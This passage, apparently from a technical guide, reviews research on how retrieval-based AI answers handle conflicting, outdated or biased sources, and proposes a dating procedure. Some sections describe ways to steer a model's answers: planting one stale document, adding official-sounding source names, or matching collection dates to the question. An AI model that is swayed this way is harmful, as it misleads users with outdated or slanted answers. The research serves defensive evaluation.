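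Here are three invented answers, again with italics for the words that make the difference. The first two are poor:

> Aspartame *raises* the risk of cancer by 13%.

> The evidence on aspartame and cancer *is mixed*.

The third is good:

> A large observational study found a 13% higher risk of cancer among people who consumed a lot of artificial sweeteners. *The biologist Philip Landrigan* says this confirms earlier evidence from animals. However, *the International Sweeteners Association, an industry group,* says the case against aspartame relies on discredited research. They disagree about *whether aspartame causes the extra cancers*, which an observational study cannot prove. Regulators around the world allow aspartame.

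The answers "raises the risk" and "is mixed" are both collapsed viewpoints. The first takes one side, and the second blends the two sides into a statement that neither made, without telling the reader who disagrees or why.

The good answer states each view and identifies who holds it, so the reader can take into account that one critic speaks for the industry. It also explains what the disagreement depends on, so the reader knows what kind of study could settle it. It states the undisputed points without hedging. Putting "some say" in front of every sentence would have made even the regulators' approval sound controversial.

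In a dispute about values, opposing sides may accept the same facts but weigh them differently. The answer should then say what each side considers more important.

### How often models manage it

With a plain prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash in thinking mode followed the expected behaviour on only 36.2% of the contested queries in CONFLICTS, by far its worst result for any conflict type. When the prompt included the correct conflict type, the figure rose to 87.9%. Cattan and colleagues read a sample of the failures and found that the model had either given only one viewpoint or given several with a strong bias toward one.

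In the rerun by Khatri and colleagues, which used an apparently more lenient judge prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking off scored 82.4% with the plain prompt and 97.1% with the gold type. These scores aren't comparable with those in the original study, but in both studies the gold type eliminated a little over 80% of the failures. The failure rate fell from 63.8% to 12.1% in the original study and from 17.6% to 2.9% in the rerun. The model can evidently write a balanced summary but often doesn't unless it is told that the question calls for one.

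Neither judge saw the search results, so an answer that left out one position could still pass. A test needs a list of the positions in the sources to detect such omissions.

### NatConfQA and its conflicting pairs

Nachshoni and colleagues published such a test, NatConfQA, in August 2025. They built it from two existing fact-checking datasets. CLIMATE-FEVER pairs climate claims with evidence from Wikipedia, and HEALTHVER pairs health claims with evidence from the abstracts of COVID-19 research papers. A label marks each piece of evidence as supporting the claim, refuting it or neutral.

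A claim with both supporting and refuting evidence probably involves a real disagreement. The team found 188 such groups, after keeping only one HEALTHVER claim per topic because many were near duplicates. They then replaced each evidence sentence with the passage around it, since a system that retrieves documents has to find the relevant sentence itself. Two annotators turned each group into questions:

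1. They checked that the supporting and refuting evidence really conflicted.
2. They wrote an open question that would bring out the conflict, and listed every answer in the evidence.
3. They labelled each pair of answers as conflicting or not.
4. Where possible, they also wrote a yes/no version of the question.

The annotators also wrote questions for claims without refuting evidence, as a control. Of the resulting 677 questions, 269 have conflicting answers and 408 don't. The 269 consist of 89 open questions and 180 yes/no questions. A third person checked 40 of the 677 and agreed with 93% of the answers and 92% of the pairs labelled as conflicting.

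Labelling pairs makes it possible to check whether a model reports the right disagreement, instead of merely mentioning that there is one. A language model, o4-mini, splits the response into separate answers and notes which of them the response presents as conflicting. Two scores follow:

conflict recall = gold conflicting pairs that the response presents as conflicting ÷ all gold conflicting pairs

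conflict precision = pairs presented as conflicting that do conflict in the passages ÷ all pairs presented as conflicting

Suppose the passages for a question about aspartame give three answers: it raises the risk of cancer, it doesn't, and it leaves blood sugar unchanged. Of the three pairs of answers, only the pair about cancer conflicts. A response that reports a dispute about cancer and treats the blood sugar finding as settled has a conflict precision and recall of 1. A response that claims all three answers conflict with one another still has a recall of 1, but its precision is 1/3. A response that mentions only the higher cancer risk has a recall of 0.

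In NatConfQA, answer recall is the share of gold answers that appear in the response.

The team tested eight models with two prompts in May 2025. The plain prompt was a request for one concise sentence with every distinct answer in the passages. The other prompt added a one-sentence instruction to say which answers conflict and to stay neutral. The table covers the 269 questions with conflicting answers.

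| Model | Answer recall, plain prompt (%) | Conflict recall, plain prompt (%) | Conflict recall when asked for conflicts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.3 | 37.8 | 65.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63.8 | 54.7 | 62.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65.2 | 55.5 | 70.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 60.6 | 46.0 | 70.7 |
| o3 | 71.1 | 67.8 | 84.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7 | 61.8 | 79.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.0 | 50.6 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.0 | 50.3 | 59.3 |

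With the plain prompt, the models reported between 37.8% and 67.8% of the conflicts. They rarely reported conflicts that didn't exist, since conflict precision was above 80% for every model. They left out between 29% and 44% of the answers, even though the prompt instructed them to include all of them. The one-sentence limit on responses may have contributed, so a system that allows longer responses might do better.

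Asking for conflicts raised conflict recall for all eight models, by 7.5 to 27.6 points. GPT-4o gained the most and moved from last place to the middle of the group. The added sentence did little harm on the control questions, which the team tested on four of the models. Scores for finding the right answers fell by 0.1 to 1.2 points for three models and by 5.5 for DeepSeek-R1. These scores don't measure whether an answer sounds needlessly doubtful, so they don't contradict the increase in hedging that Cattan and colleagues found when they had a model think about conflict first.

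The exact levels in the table are uncertain because o4-mini scored the responses. When a person scored 120 responses from o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both models had a conflict recall of only 46.7% with the plain prompt, well below the table's 67.8% and 61.8%. With the added sentence, they reached 73.4% and 80.0%. Each combination of model and prompt had only about 30 responses, so the difference from the table could be partly chance. Asking for conflicts raised recall a lot whether the person or o4-mini did the scoring.

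### When only some of the answers conflict

Some open questions in NatConfQA, like the aspartame example, have both conflicting and compatible answers. These questions were the hardest for the models. The table gives average conflict recall for the eight models.

| Questions | Plain prompt (%) | When asked for conflicts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 54.5 | 71.3 |
| Open, all answers conflict | 53.1 | 72.9 |
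| Open, only some answers conflict | 46.0 | 53.3 |

The added sentence raised recall by 17 to 20 points when every answer was in dispute but by only 7 points when some were not. The 7-point gain may not be real, because each of the two figures has a margin of error of nearly 6 points. A general instruction to look for conflicts seems to help a model notice a debate but not identify which points are in dispute.

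A single label, such as "conflicting opinions", is least useful for these questions. A builder could instead have the model list the answers first, mark which pairs can't both be true, and write the summary from that list. Nachshoni and colleagues didn't test this method, but it follows the way their annotators worked, and a person could check the list.

### How a disagreement disappears from an answer

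To see how models fail, an annotator read 160 responses that o3, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave to questions with conflicting sources. All the responses came from the plain prompt, and half had an error. In the examples below, which are from the same paper, Gt means gigatonnes, or billions of tonnes.

| Error | Share of errors | Answers in the sources | Model's response |
|---|---|---|---|
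| Chooses one answer | 42% | Antarctica gains 82 Gt of ice a year; it loses 220 Gt | It is gaining 82 Gt a year |
| Generalises | 17% | The global temperature has risen by 0.45 °C; by 0.8 °C | It has risen by between 0.45 and 0.8 °C |
| Invents a reconciliation | 13% | The temperature has risen by 0.45 °C since 1900; by 0.8 °C | It rose by 0.45 °C until 1945, and then by 0.8 °C |
| Doesn't answer | 5% | Greenland loses 200 to 300 Gt of ice a year; about 220 Gt | Greenland is a large landmass covered in ice |

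The shares add up to 77%, and the other errors presumably fitted none of the four categories.

Choosing one answer is the most obvious way to collapse opposing viewpoints. In the Antarctica example, the reader learns that the ice is growing but not that another source says it is shrinking. A citation wouldn't reveal the disagreement, because the cited page would support the claim that the ice is growing.

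Generalising also merges the opposing views, though less visibly. "Between 0.45 and 0.8 °C" reads like one estimate with a margin of error, but the sources gave two estimates. A range can be accurate if the answer says where it comes from, for example "One source puts the rise at 0.45 °C and another at 0.8 °C."

An invented reconciliation is also collapse, even though the response includes both numbers. The model removed the conflict by assigning the numbers to different periods, which no source had done. This error is harder to catch than the others because the same answer would be correct if the sources were complementary and had measured different periods. The safest check is to require a citation for the detail that reconciles the sources, in this case the year 1945.

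Failing to answer is a different fault from making one view look like the only one. The sentence about Greenland presents no view, so it leaves the reader uninformed but doesn't mislead them. Most people would notice that it didn't answer their question and ask again.

The Greenland example also shows some noise in the data. A loss of about 220 Gt is within the range of 200 to 300 Gt, so the two answers are compatible. Cattan and colleagues would treat this as a difference in detail, and one direct answer would be enough.

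NatConfQA doesn't check whether a response explains the disagreement. A response that reports that two sources differ about aspartame could get full marks without mentioning observational studies. Someone building a test set can list the reasons for each position alongside the position, then check how many of those reasons a response includes.

### Why "balanced" prompts seemed to change little

Liu and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they asked for balance. They took 100 contested questions with conflicting web pages and had three models write a three-paragraph report on the main topic of each question. For example, if the question was whether infinite scrolling is good web design, the model would write about infinite scrolling. One prompt didn't mention conflict. The "balanced" prompt had instructions to be cautious, consider all perspectives and acknowledge conflicts. The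 "super-balanced" prompt added detailed rules, such as attributing information and avoiding definite claims unless the sources agree.

They scored the reports with ConflictScore. The table shows CS-C, the share of claims that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts, so lower is better.

| Model | Plain | Balanced | Super-balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
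| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

About half of the claims were in dispute regardless of the prompt, and the detailed rules made Qwen3-32B perform slightly worse. Liu and colleagues conclude that prompting alone may have little effect, though they call the results suggestive rather than conclusive.

The other score, CS-R, gives an idea of which side the reports took. It was 0.146 for GPT-5.4 Mini with the plain prompt. Dividing this by the CS-C of 0.513 gives about 0.28, so on average no more than 28% of the documents with a position on a disputed claim contradicted it. The claims mostly matched the majority of the retrieved pages. This is partly because the scoring counts a document as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it.

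The metric may also fail to register real improvements. A model that follows the attribution rule might write "Landrigan says that the study confirms the animal evidence" and "The sweeteners association says that the research is discredited." ConflictScore can treat these as two one-sided claims and count both as disputed, even though a neutral summary should contain both. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be one reason the super-balanced prompt did no better.

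The test therefore doesn't show that asking for balance is useless. NatConfQA checks directly whether a response presents two answers as conflicting, and adding one sentence to the prompt clearly improved that result. The tasks also differ, because a report on a broad topic makes many claims that the prompt's author didn't have in mind. For contested questions, a builder should prefer a test based on pairs of answers, and should read some of the reports before concluding from ConflictScore that a prompt has failed.

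### What makes a source persuasive to a model

Wan and colleagues studied what determines which side a model favours when it gives only one side or slants its summary. They gave models a contested yes/no question with two paragraphs from real web pages, one supporting each answer. The model had to answer yes or no from the text alone. They paired each paragraph with at least five opposing paragraphs and showed each pair in both orders. A paragraph's win rate was the share of these trials in which the model gave the answer it supported.

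Paragraphs that closely matched the wording and topic of the question won more often with every model except GPT-4. How easy a paragraph was to read made no difference. The researchers then edited paragraphs to see what would change the result. Adding a line at the top that said which question the text was about raised the win rate substantially, although it added no evidence. Adding scientific references or rewriting the text in a neutral tone had no benefit and sometimes lowered the win rate. (The comparison was with paragraphs that had only gained the words "Thanks for reading!")

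This result is worrying because people who judge web pages tend to care about references and tone. It comes from 2023 models, including LLaMA-2 Chat and Claude Instant, and newer ones may weigh evidence better. The models also had to pick one side, so the result doesn't show how they would divide the space in a summary.

A newer study looked at the source's name instead of its text. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open models on 7,440 pairs of records about invented people, places and things. The records in a pair differed in one fact, such as a date of birth, and the models couldn't know the answer from training. The researchers first measured how likely a model was to choose the answer in record A when neither record had a source. They then attributed the records to invented sources and measured again:

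source preference = probability of A with sources named − probability of A without sources

If naming a newspaper as the source of record A and a private person as the source of record B raises the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.65, the model's preference for the newspaper in that pair is 0.15.

Taken together, the models ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and private people and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All 13 preferred records with a source to those marked "No source available", as well as newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title had only a weak effect. Schuster and colleagues also found that repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse these preferences, which a later section covers.

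The records gave no reason to believe one date over another, so the cautious response was to say the question couldn't be answered. When the researchers offered that option, most models still chose one of the two answers most of the time. The three OLMo-2 models gave that option a probability of 1.3% or less.

The two studies changed different things, although they may seem to disagree about whether credibility matters to a model. Wan and colleagues left out web addresses and altered the text, while Schuster and colleagues kept the text plain and altered only the label. Models seem to respond more to an official-sounding label than to signs of careful work in the text. The newspapers and agencies in the second study didn't exist, so a credible-sounding name was enough, and anyone who can publish a page can choose one.

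Asking a model which sources it trusts is a poor way to find out what influences its answers. Wan and colleagues had models rate single paragraphs from 1 to 5 for how convincing they were, and the ratings had little to do with which paragraphs the models' answers followed when paragraphs conflicted. Schuster and colleagues asked models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 combinations of model and source type, the model's stated preference was the opposite of the one its answers had shown. A developer can learn more by swapping the source names on two opposing pages, or by adding the question's wording to one of them, and checking whether the slant of the model's summary changes.

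### The dispute over false balance

False balance gives a poorly supported view the same standing as a well-supported one. According to *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), it often begins when well-meaning journalists present both sides so that readers can decide for themselves. This works for opinions but not for facts that anyone can verify.

In one NatConfQA question, the passages give both "yes" and "no" to whether greenhouse gases increase the Earth's temperature, and the dataset labels the two answers as conflicting. A model that answers only "yes" fails to report the conflict, although many readers would call that the better answer. Some of the responses marked as errors for choosing one answer may therefore have been sensible. However, a response doesn't have to give both answers equal weight. The judge counts an answer as included even if the response says it is wrong, so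 "Greenhouse gases warm the Earth, although one passage denies it" could get full marks.

One of the two main positions is that a model should report every view in its sources and leave the judgment to the reader. Khatri and colleagues lean this way. They warn that inexpensive classifiers could help someone suppress minority viewpoints, and they note that when opinions conflict, a model is expected to present all of them. Wan and colleagues add that people differ in which websites they find credible and may not want a model to choose for them.

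The best argument for reporting every view comes from the experiments on persuasion. A model that appears to weigh the evidence may be responding to how closely a page matches the question or how official its name sounds. Reporting every view at least prevents these hidden influences from deciding which view the answer favors.

The best argument against giving every retrieved page equal space is that the pages are already a biased sample. For ConflictingQA, Wan and colleagues searched separately for pages that said yes and pages that said no, so the number of pages on each side doesn't reflect how many experts hold each view. An ordinary search is also biased, because it favours pages that match the query. A model that gives every page equal space therefore weights each view by how many pages the search returned for it.

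The other position is that a model should weight views by evidence and expertise. Cattan and colleagues hint at this when they ask for the "authoritative perspectives" in the sources. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites science communication research which found that presenting a settled question as a debate makes the public less sure that experts agree. Labelling the weaker view as wrong may not fully prevent this, since *The Table of Media Bias Elements* cites evidence that false claims can sway an audience even after a fact-check.

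Critics can reply that someone has to decide what counts as settled, and a model may decide badly. An early test by Liu and colleagues gives this objection some support. The researchers had gpt-oss-20b judge how trustworthy each document was before it reconsidered its answers to factual questions, and its accuracy rose only from 85.03% to 85.19%, or about one more correct answer in 600.

The model can rely on a source, rather than its own judgment, for how much weight to give each view. The source might be a review that pools many trials or a statement from a medical regulator, and the answer can cite it like any other source. "A review of 30 trials found no effect, while one small trial found a benefit" gives both findings and lets the reader see why one deserves more trust. If no retrieved page describes the state of the evidence, the system can search for one, or the answer can say that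 it is unclear how much support each side has.

It isn't known how often retrieved pages cause false balance in models' answers. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* tested several models on questions of scientific consensus and found that false balance was not the main failure when users voiced scepticism. This is reassuring about pressure from users, but a model that answers a sceptical user correctly could still give too much space to a sceptical page in its search results, because the page looks like evidence.

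### Vaccination and the developers' own rules

The vaccination question is a useful test of both positions. Perplexity answered it without mentioning the exceptions in its documents. A model that gives every document equal weight might write "Some sources recommend vaccination for everyone, while others advise against it for some people." The documents support both halves of that sentence, but it makes medical advice with exceptions sound like a dispute between doctors.

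A model can also go wrong by weighing the documents carelessly. If it follows the dominant message and drops the rest, it repeats Perplexity's answer and gives bad advice to a reader with a severe allergy. The exceptions may appear in fewer documents, but no expert disputes them. The model should therefore weigh each claim separately, and both the recommendation and the exceptions have strong support. A claim that vaccines are generally dangerous would be different, because the evidence is against it. If a page making that claim turned up in the results, the answer could leave it out or mention it briefly and explain why it is wrong.

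The rules that OpenAI and Anthropic publish for their models lean toward weighing factual claims and reporting disputes about values. In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI told models to describe significant views fairly, especially those backed by reliable sources. Models were also to explain how much support each view has and give it attention accordingly. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to give balanced information on contested questions and, by default, not to offer personal opinions on divisive political issues. Anthropic adds that this does not justify false balance, and that Claude should speak plainly where the evidence is clear.

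Someone who wants every view reported can fairly object that these rules leave the model to decide which views are significant and when the evidence is clear. This objection is strongest when experts are still divided or the model has seen only a few pages. Both sets of rules address those cases by requiring several views when a question is open, but recognising an open question is hard, and neither document gives a procedure for it.

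Weighing the evidence is the better default on factual questions, as long as the answer cites a source for the weight it gives each side. Builders should test the system on factual questions, questions of value, and some settled questions where they have added one page that denies the consensus to the sources. If that page changes the answer from a clear statement to a debate, the system is creating false balance. Builders should also remove pages from one side of an open question until a single good one is left, and check that the answer still reports that side's view.

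## Answering when some sources are out of date

When sources disagree because the facts have changed, the answer should lead with the current figure and its date, and mark any older figures as outdated. In the example described earlier, about visitors to the International Space Station, the answer that Cattan and colleagues accept gives 279 as of March 2024 before it mentions 258 and 244. The answer they reject also includes a date, but it leads with 258, a count almost two years older than the latest one in the search results.

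A date also helps later readers. More people have visited the station since March 2024, and a reader who sees that date knows the count may be too low.

### Four dates for one page

To decide which figure is current, a system needs a date, and a single page can have four. Suppose a museum's website gives the count of 258:

- The count held in May 2022.
- The museum published the page in June 2022.
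- Someone revised the page in 2025 to fix a broken link.
- A crawler, a program that copies web pages for a search engine, collected the page in November 2026.

Only the first date shows how current the count is. A system that ranked pages by revision or collection date would put this page above one from March 2024 that has the better count, 279.

The first date is also the hardest to get. If it is given at all, it is usually somewhere in the text, while software can supply the other three as structured fields. Publication and revision dates are still useful as limits, since a page can't report anything that happened after its last revision. A collection date is a much weaker limit, because a crawler can copy a page years after anyone last changed it.

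### Why knowing the type helps less here

Cattan and colleagues combine their results for outdated information and misinformation because both require the model to choose one correct answer. With the plain prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash in thinking mode behaved as expected on 74.2% of these queries. This rose to 75.8% when the model predicted the type of conflict first, 78.8% when the prompt defined all five types, and 80.3% when the prompt gave the correct type. The last column of this table shows the share of failures that giving the correct type eliminated.

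| Conflict type | Plain prompt (%) | Gold type given (%) | Failures removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting opinions | 36.2 | 87.9 | 81 |
| Complementary information | 83.3 | 94.7 | 68 |
| No conflict | 78.4 | 90.1 | 54 |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2 | 80.3 | 24 |

The gain in the last row amounts to about four answers in a group of 67 queries, so it could be chance.

The gain is probably small because the label "outdated information" indicates that one answer is current but not which one. The label "conflicting opinions", by contrast, specifies nearly all of the answer's form, which is to report each side. The "outdated information" label changed how the model presented its answers but didn't help it find the right ones. Answer recall, which does check for the right answer, supports this explanation. It was 90.8% for the same model with the plain prompt and 89.9%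 with the gold type, although these figures also include queries without a conflict.

Cattan and colleagues also found that when some sources were outdated, the model often hedged or listed several possible answers, possibly because it couldn't tell which page was current.

Khatri and colleagues scored outdated queries separately in their rerun. With thinking off, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave good answers to 40 of the 55 outdated queries (72.7%) with the plain prompt and 48 (87.3%) when the prompt included the gold type. That is a larger gain, but outdated queries were still the weakest group even with the gold type.

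An adherence judge can miss an old figure that a model confidently presents as current, so for these queries a builder should check answer recall as well as adherence.

### How a collection date can change the answer

A model can be given the right page and the right revision date and still answer according to the collection date, which should make no difference. Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* by giving models two versions of the same Wikipedia page and changing only the collection dates.

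One example asks which team the ice hockey player Jordan Harris plays for, with 16 July 2025 as the requested time. The model's input has these dates:

| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Columbus Blue Jackets | Boston Bruins |
| Revision date | 30 August 2024 | 8 July 2025 |
| Collection date, arrangement A | 17 July 2025 | 16 July 2025 |
| Collection date, arrangement B | 16 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 |

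The right answer is the Boston Bruins in both arrangements. The newer version was the latest one available on 16 July, and it lists Columbus among Harris's former teams. Copying an old version of a page doesn't update it, so the day the crawler copied each version shouldn't affect the answer. The prompt also explained what the two kinds of date meant. The only change in arrangement B is that the older version has the collection date that matches the question.

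Oh and colleagues ran this test on 595 pages with five open-weight models. They showed the two versions in both orders and counted an answer as correct if it matched an accepted form of the right one. Accuracy was 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points lower in arrangement B than in arrangement A. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 77.1% to 28.3%, and Phi-4 fell from 51.0% to 3.7%. The models mostly switched to the old answer, whose share rose by 37.6 to 49.8 points.

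A repeat of the test used 128 other pages and several versions of the prompt. One version included an instruction not to use the collection date to choose between the sources. Another included an explanation that both texts were archived versions of the same page, and that an old version did not replace a newer one just because it was fetched later. The table shows the loss in correct answers, in points.

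| Model | 595 pages | 128 pages, original prompt | 128 pages, told to ignore collection dates | 128 pages, told that both texts are archived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.1 | 37.9 | 42.2 | 43.4 |
| Phi-4 | 47.3 | 42.6 | 43.0 | 45.3 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 51.4 | 47.7 | 47.3 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 37.6 | 39.5 | 37.9 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 48.8 | 52.7 | 50.8 | 52.3 |

Neither instruction removed the effect, and the explanation about archives made it worse for Mistral-Small-24B. Renaming the date field or moving it below the text didn't remove the effect either.

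Further tests ruled out several simple explanations:

- The models might favour whichever page the crawler collected first. But when Oh and colleagues used the question date and the day before it, so that the matching date was the later one, the models still lost 29.0 to 39.6 points.
- They might be matching identical strings of characters. But writing the date in the question in words, as in "July 16, 2025", left losses of 31.6 to 53.1 points.
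- They might remember the old answer from training. But on 128 records about invented organisations and people, the losses were even larger, at 92.2 to 95.7 points.

The collection date didn't always have to match the question date exactly. When the two collection dates were a day and a week after the question date, four of the five models still lost 28.2 to 38.9 points if the older version had the closer date, while Qwen2.5-7B had no measurable loss. When both collection dates were months after the question date, swapping them had no clear effect on any model. The models seem to treat a page collected on or near the question date as if its contents described that date, though the experiment doesn't show how this happens inside them.

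This could happen in a working system. Suppose a user asks about today. The system has just fetched an old copy of a page from a mirror site, but for the current page it uses a copy it saved yesterday. The old copy then has today's date, which matches the question. Oh and colleagues assigned the dates themselves, so their results don't show how often this happens in practice.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did much better. On the 128 Wikipedia pages, the swap changed their scores by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, too little to distinguish from no effect. On the invented records, both models were right every time at high effort, a setting that allows more reasoning. At low effort, Claude Fable 5.1 lost 14.1 points, mainly because it wrote longer responses that no longer matched the expected answer exactly. All but one of its 256 responses in the harder arrangement included the current answer,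 although 21 of them also mentioned the old one.

Both of these models reason before they answer, which may be part of the explanation. In a separate test, turning on thinking reduced Qwen3.5-35B's loss from 30.1 to 11.1 points. But Nemotron-3-Nano also reasons, and it lost 51.8 points.

The simplest remedy is to leave collection dates out of the model's input. Even when both versions had the same, correct collection date, the five open-weight models scored 3.5 to 15.2 points lower than with no date in the prompt. The drop was statistically clear for three models. The builder can still store collection dates elsewhere for maintenance.

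### Why removing dates can change so little

Khatri and colleagues got a seemingly opposite result. They had the 11 decision models classify the conflicts in CONFLICTS again, once without the search results' publication dates and once with the dates plus each page's rank by recency. Neither change significantly changed any model's accuracy. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which they also tested, recognised 38 of the 55 outdated queries with the dates and 37 without them.

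The researchers had expected dates to matter, because one model's developer lists putting dates in order as a known weakness. They suggest that models instead recognise outdated sources from phrases in the text, such as "former" and "as of", and from the differing values themselves.

Both results can be true because the tasks are different. To classify the space station query, a model only has to detect that the pages give counts from different times, without identifying which count is current. To answer the hockey question, it has to identify the current version. A model could correctly label the two versions as "outdated information" and then name the wrong team.

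Removing a date is also different from changing it. Without a publication date, a model can still rely on clues in the text, but a collection date that matches the question adds a misleading clue that can outweigh them. Oh and colleagues found the largest effects when the date fell within a day or two of the date the question is about. Few of the publication dates in CONFLICTS are likely to be that close, because they come from real pages.

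Khatri and colleagues didn't test whether removing the dates changed the answers a model wrote, so their result isn't a reason to drop publication dates. Recognising outdated sources and writing the answer need separate tests, because a model may not use the current source even when a classifier has recognised the outdated ones.

### Old documents against a model's correct answer

Sometimes a search returns only an outdated page, and the model knows the current answer only from training. This conflict is between a source and the model's memory rather than between sources, but it matters for the same reason. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested it with 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official guidance had changed. One legal change they describe is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end the *Chevron* doctrine, under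 which courts had deferred to federal agencies for four decades.

The researchers first asked each question without a document and kept only the questions the model answered correctly. They then added one short statement of the old guidance, with its year, and counted how often the model's answer became wrong. With a neutral heading and no instruction about the document, 30% of the medical answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 37% of those from Qwen2.5 7B became wrong. When the prompt included an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with the model's own knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%.

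Across four open models and all four subjects, the rate with that instruction ranged from 17% to 91%. Larger models were not consistently safer. GPT-5.5 could give most of the current answers unaided, but a single outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers.

The highest rates need some caution because the prompt in the main test also introduced the old guidance as the "most current" documentation, so a model that followed it was doing what it had been told. The neutral condition is a fairer measure of an old page's effect, and the models still lost about a third of their correct answers there, which is a lot. The experiment also shows the risk of the common instruction to trust documents over memory. This instruction helps when the documents are current, since the models nearly always adopted the right answer from an up-to-date document, but it does harm when the only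 document is old.

In a second experiment, Ahmed and colleagues tested whether models can identify when old guidance still applies. They took 50 changes with a known end date and asked about each one twice, using the same document but giving a date before the change and then a date after it. A model should give the old answer for the earlier date and the current answer for the later one. When the prompt included only the dates, Qwen2.5 72B switched correctly in 6 of the 50 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in 7. When the prompt also stated when the guidance had stopped applying, Qwen switched correctly in all 50 cases. Llama did so in 47 when the end date was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a table. Smaller models improved much less.

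The result with dates alone is less surprising given that a guideline's date doesn't show when it was withdrawn. A model that hasn't learned about the change can't identify it from the dates. So if a builder knows that one document replaced another, the input should include "replaced on 1 March 2025" as well as the two publication dates.

### When the model favours an older fact

A model's memory can favour the older answer even if the model has also learned the newer one. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, studied this without giving the models any documents. They used the Wikidata database to collect 8,746 cases in which one person had followed another as head of state, head of government, chief executive, chairperson or head coach. They compared the probabilities that four small open models gave to the old and new names.

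With a plain question such as "Who is the chief executive of this company?", the models gave the old name a higher probability than the new one in 53% to 54% of all cases. In many of these cases, the model had probably never properly learned the new name. To exclude them, Hossain and colleagues kept only the cases where the new name was sufficiently probable when the question included a date. In 4.1% to 10.3% of the remaining cases, the models favoured the old name on the plain question but the new one on the dated question. Starting the question with "As of" and a date recovered the new name in 61% to 81% of these cases.

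That recovery rate is partly due to the researchers selecting cases where a dated question already favoured the new name. The models were also base models, which have no training as assistants, and the largest had only 8 billion parameters. Still, putting the date in the question takes little effort. It may also help when one retrieved page is old and matches the model's memory, though Hossain and colleagues didn't test that.

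Adding today's date may also give the question a date that a page's collection date can match, as in the hockey example. A builder who adds it has even more reason to remove collection dates from the input.

### Deciding which source is current

These results suggest a procedure. Nobody has tested it as a whole, but each step addresses a failure described above.

1. Establish the date the question is about. For "How many people have been on the International Space Station?" this is today, and the system should write today's date into the prompt. For "Which team did Jordan Harris play for in January 2025?" it is January 2025.
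2. Find out when each page's answer held. Look first for phrases in the text such as "as of March 2024" or "effective from", then for events that the page mentions. If there is nothing in the text, use the publication or revision date as the latest possible date. Ignore the collection date.
3. Set aside answers that no longer applied on the date in question, or did not apply yet. For counts and other measurements, take the latest one up to that date.
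4. Check that the remaining answer measures what the user asked about and comes from a source in a position to know.
5. Give the answer with its date. If the date is unknown, say so instead of writing "currently".

For some questions, step 2 has a shortcut. The number of people who have ever visited the space station can't fall, so if two reliable pages count visitors the same way, the higher total is more recent. This doesn't work for numbers that can fall, such as a town's population.

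When the dates are reliable, ordinary code can filter or rank pages by date before the model sees them. Oh and colleagues tested filtering with questions about the earlier of two dates, before the newer version of the page existed. Passing on only the latest version available at that time raised accuracy by 15.0 to 30.9 points compared with passing on both versions without collection dates. Ahmed and colleagues tested a program that ranked documents by relevance and recency. When the dates were accurate, the share of correct answers that old documents overturned fell by 4.6 to 10.0 points. The gain was small without dates, and wrong dates could move outdated documents up the ranking.

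A question about the past may need an older source rather than the newest one. If an importer asks what duty applied to a shipment in 2019, the answer is the rate in force that year, even though a later rule has replaced it. Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Time Present and Time Past*, built a benchmark for this problem, with 3,050 questions about Bangladeshi customs documents from 1969 to 2025. The best of nine models averaged 68.5% across the eight types of task. When the prompt began with a confident statement based on the wrong version of a rule, no model scored above 26.7% at rejecting it and giving the right answer. This is a good reason to select the version before the model answers, rather than expect the model to object to the wrong one.

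A new source can also describe a rule that has not taken effect yet. If a notice published in June changes a rate from 1 July, the old rate still applies on 20 June. The model should give the old rate and mention the coming change if it affects the user's decision.

In other cases the newest page contains old information, like the museum page with the 2025 repair or a news article that repeats a count from an old report. A slightly older page from the organisation that keeps the count is usually better, especially if the number changes slowly. If the newest page is wrong for a reason other than age, the problem is misinformation, which the next section covers.

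A page written after the date in question may be the best source about that date. A statistics office might publish a figure for 2023 and correct it in 2025. A filter that removed every page written after 2023 would discard the correction, and Oh and colleagues warn that their own selection rule has this weakness. The filter should therefore use the date each answer applies to rather than the date the page was written. If two pages give different figures for the same date, the model should use the later page's figure only if it is a correction. Otherwise, it should treat the difference as a conflict that dates can't settle.

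## Answering when sources are wrong or copy one another

If two pages give different figures for the same thing on the same date, at least one is wrong. Cattan and colleagues expect the model to answer from reliable pages and not to report the error as a rival view.

The model first has to find out which page is wrong. The question about season 5 of *Prison Break* is a fairly easy case, because the page with the right premiere date also gives the date of the last episode, and the other page probably confused the two. Knowing how an error arose is much better evidence than knowing how many pages repeat it. The answer can then give the premiere date alone. If readers are likely to have seen the other date, the answer can add that the last episode aired that day, which corrects the error without treating the wrong date as a possible answer.

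### A test with planted errors

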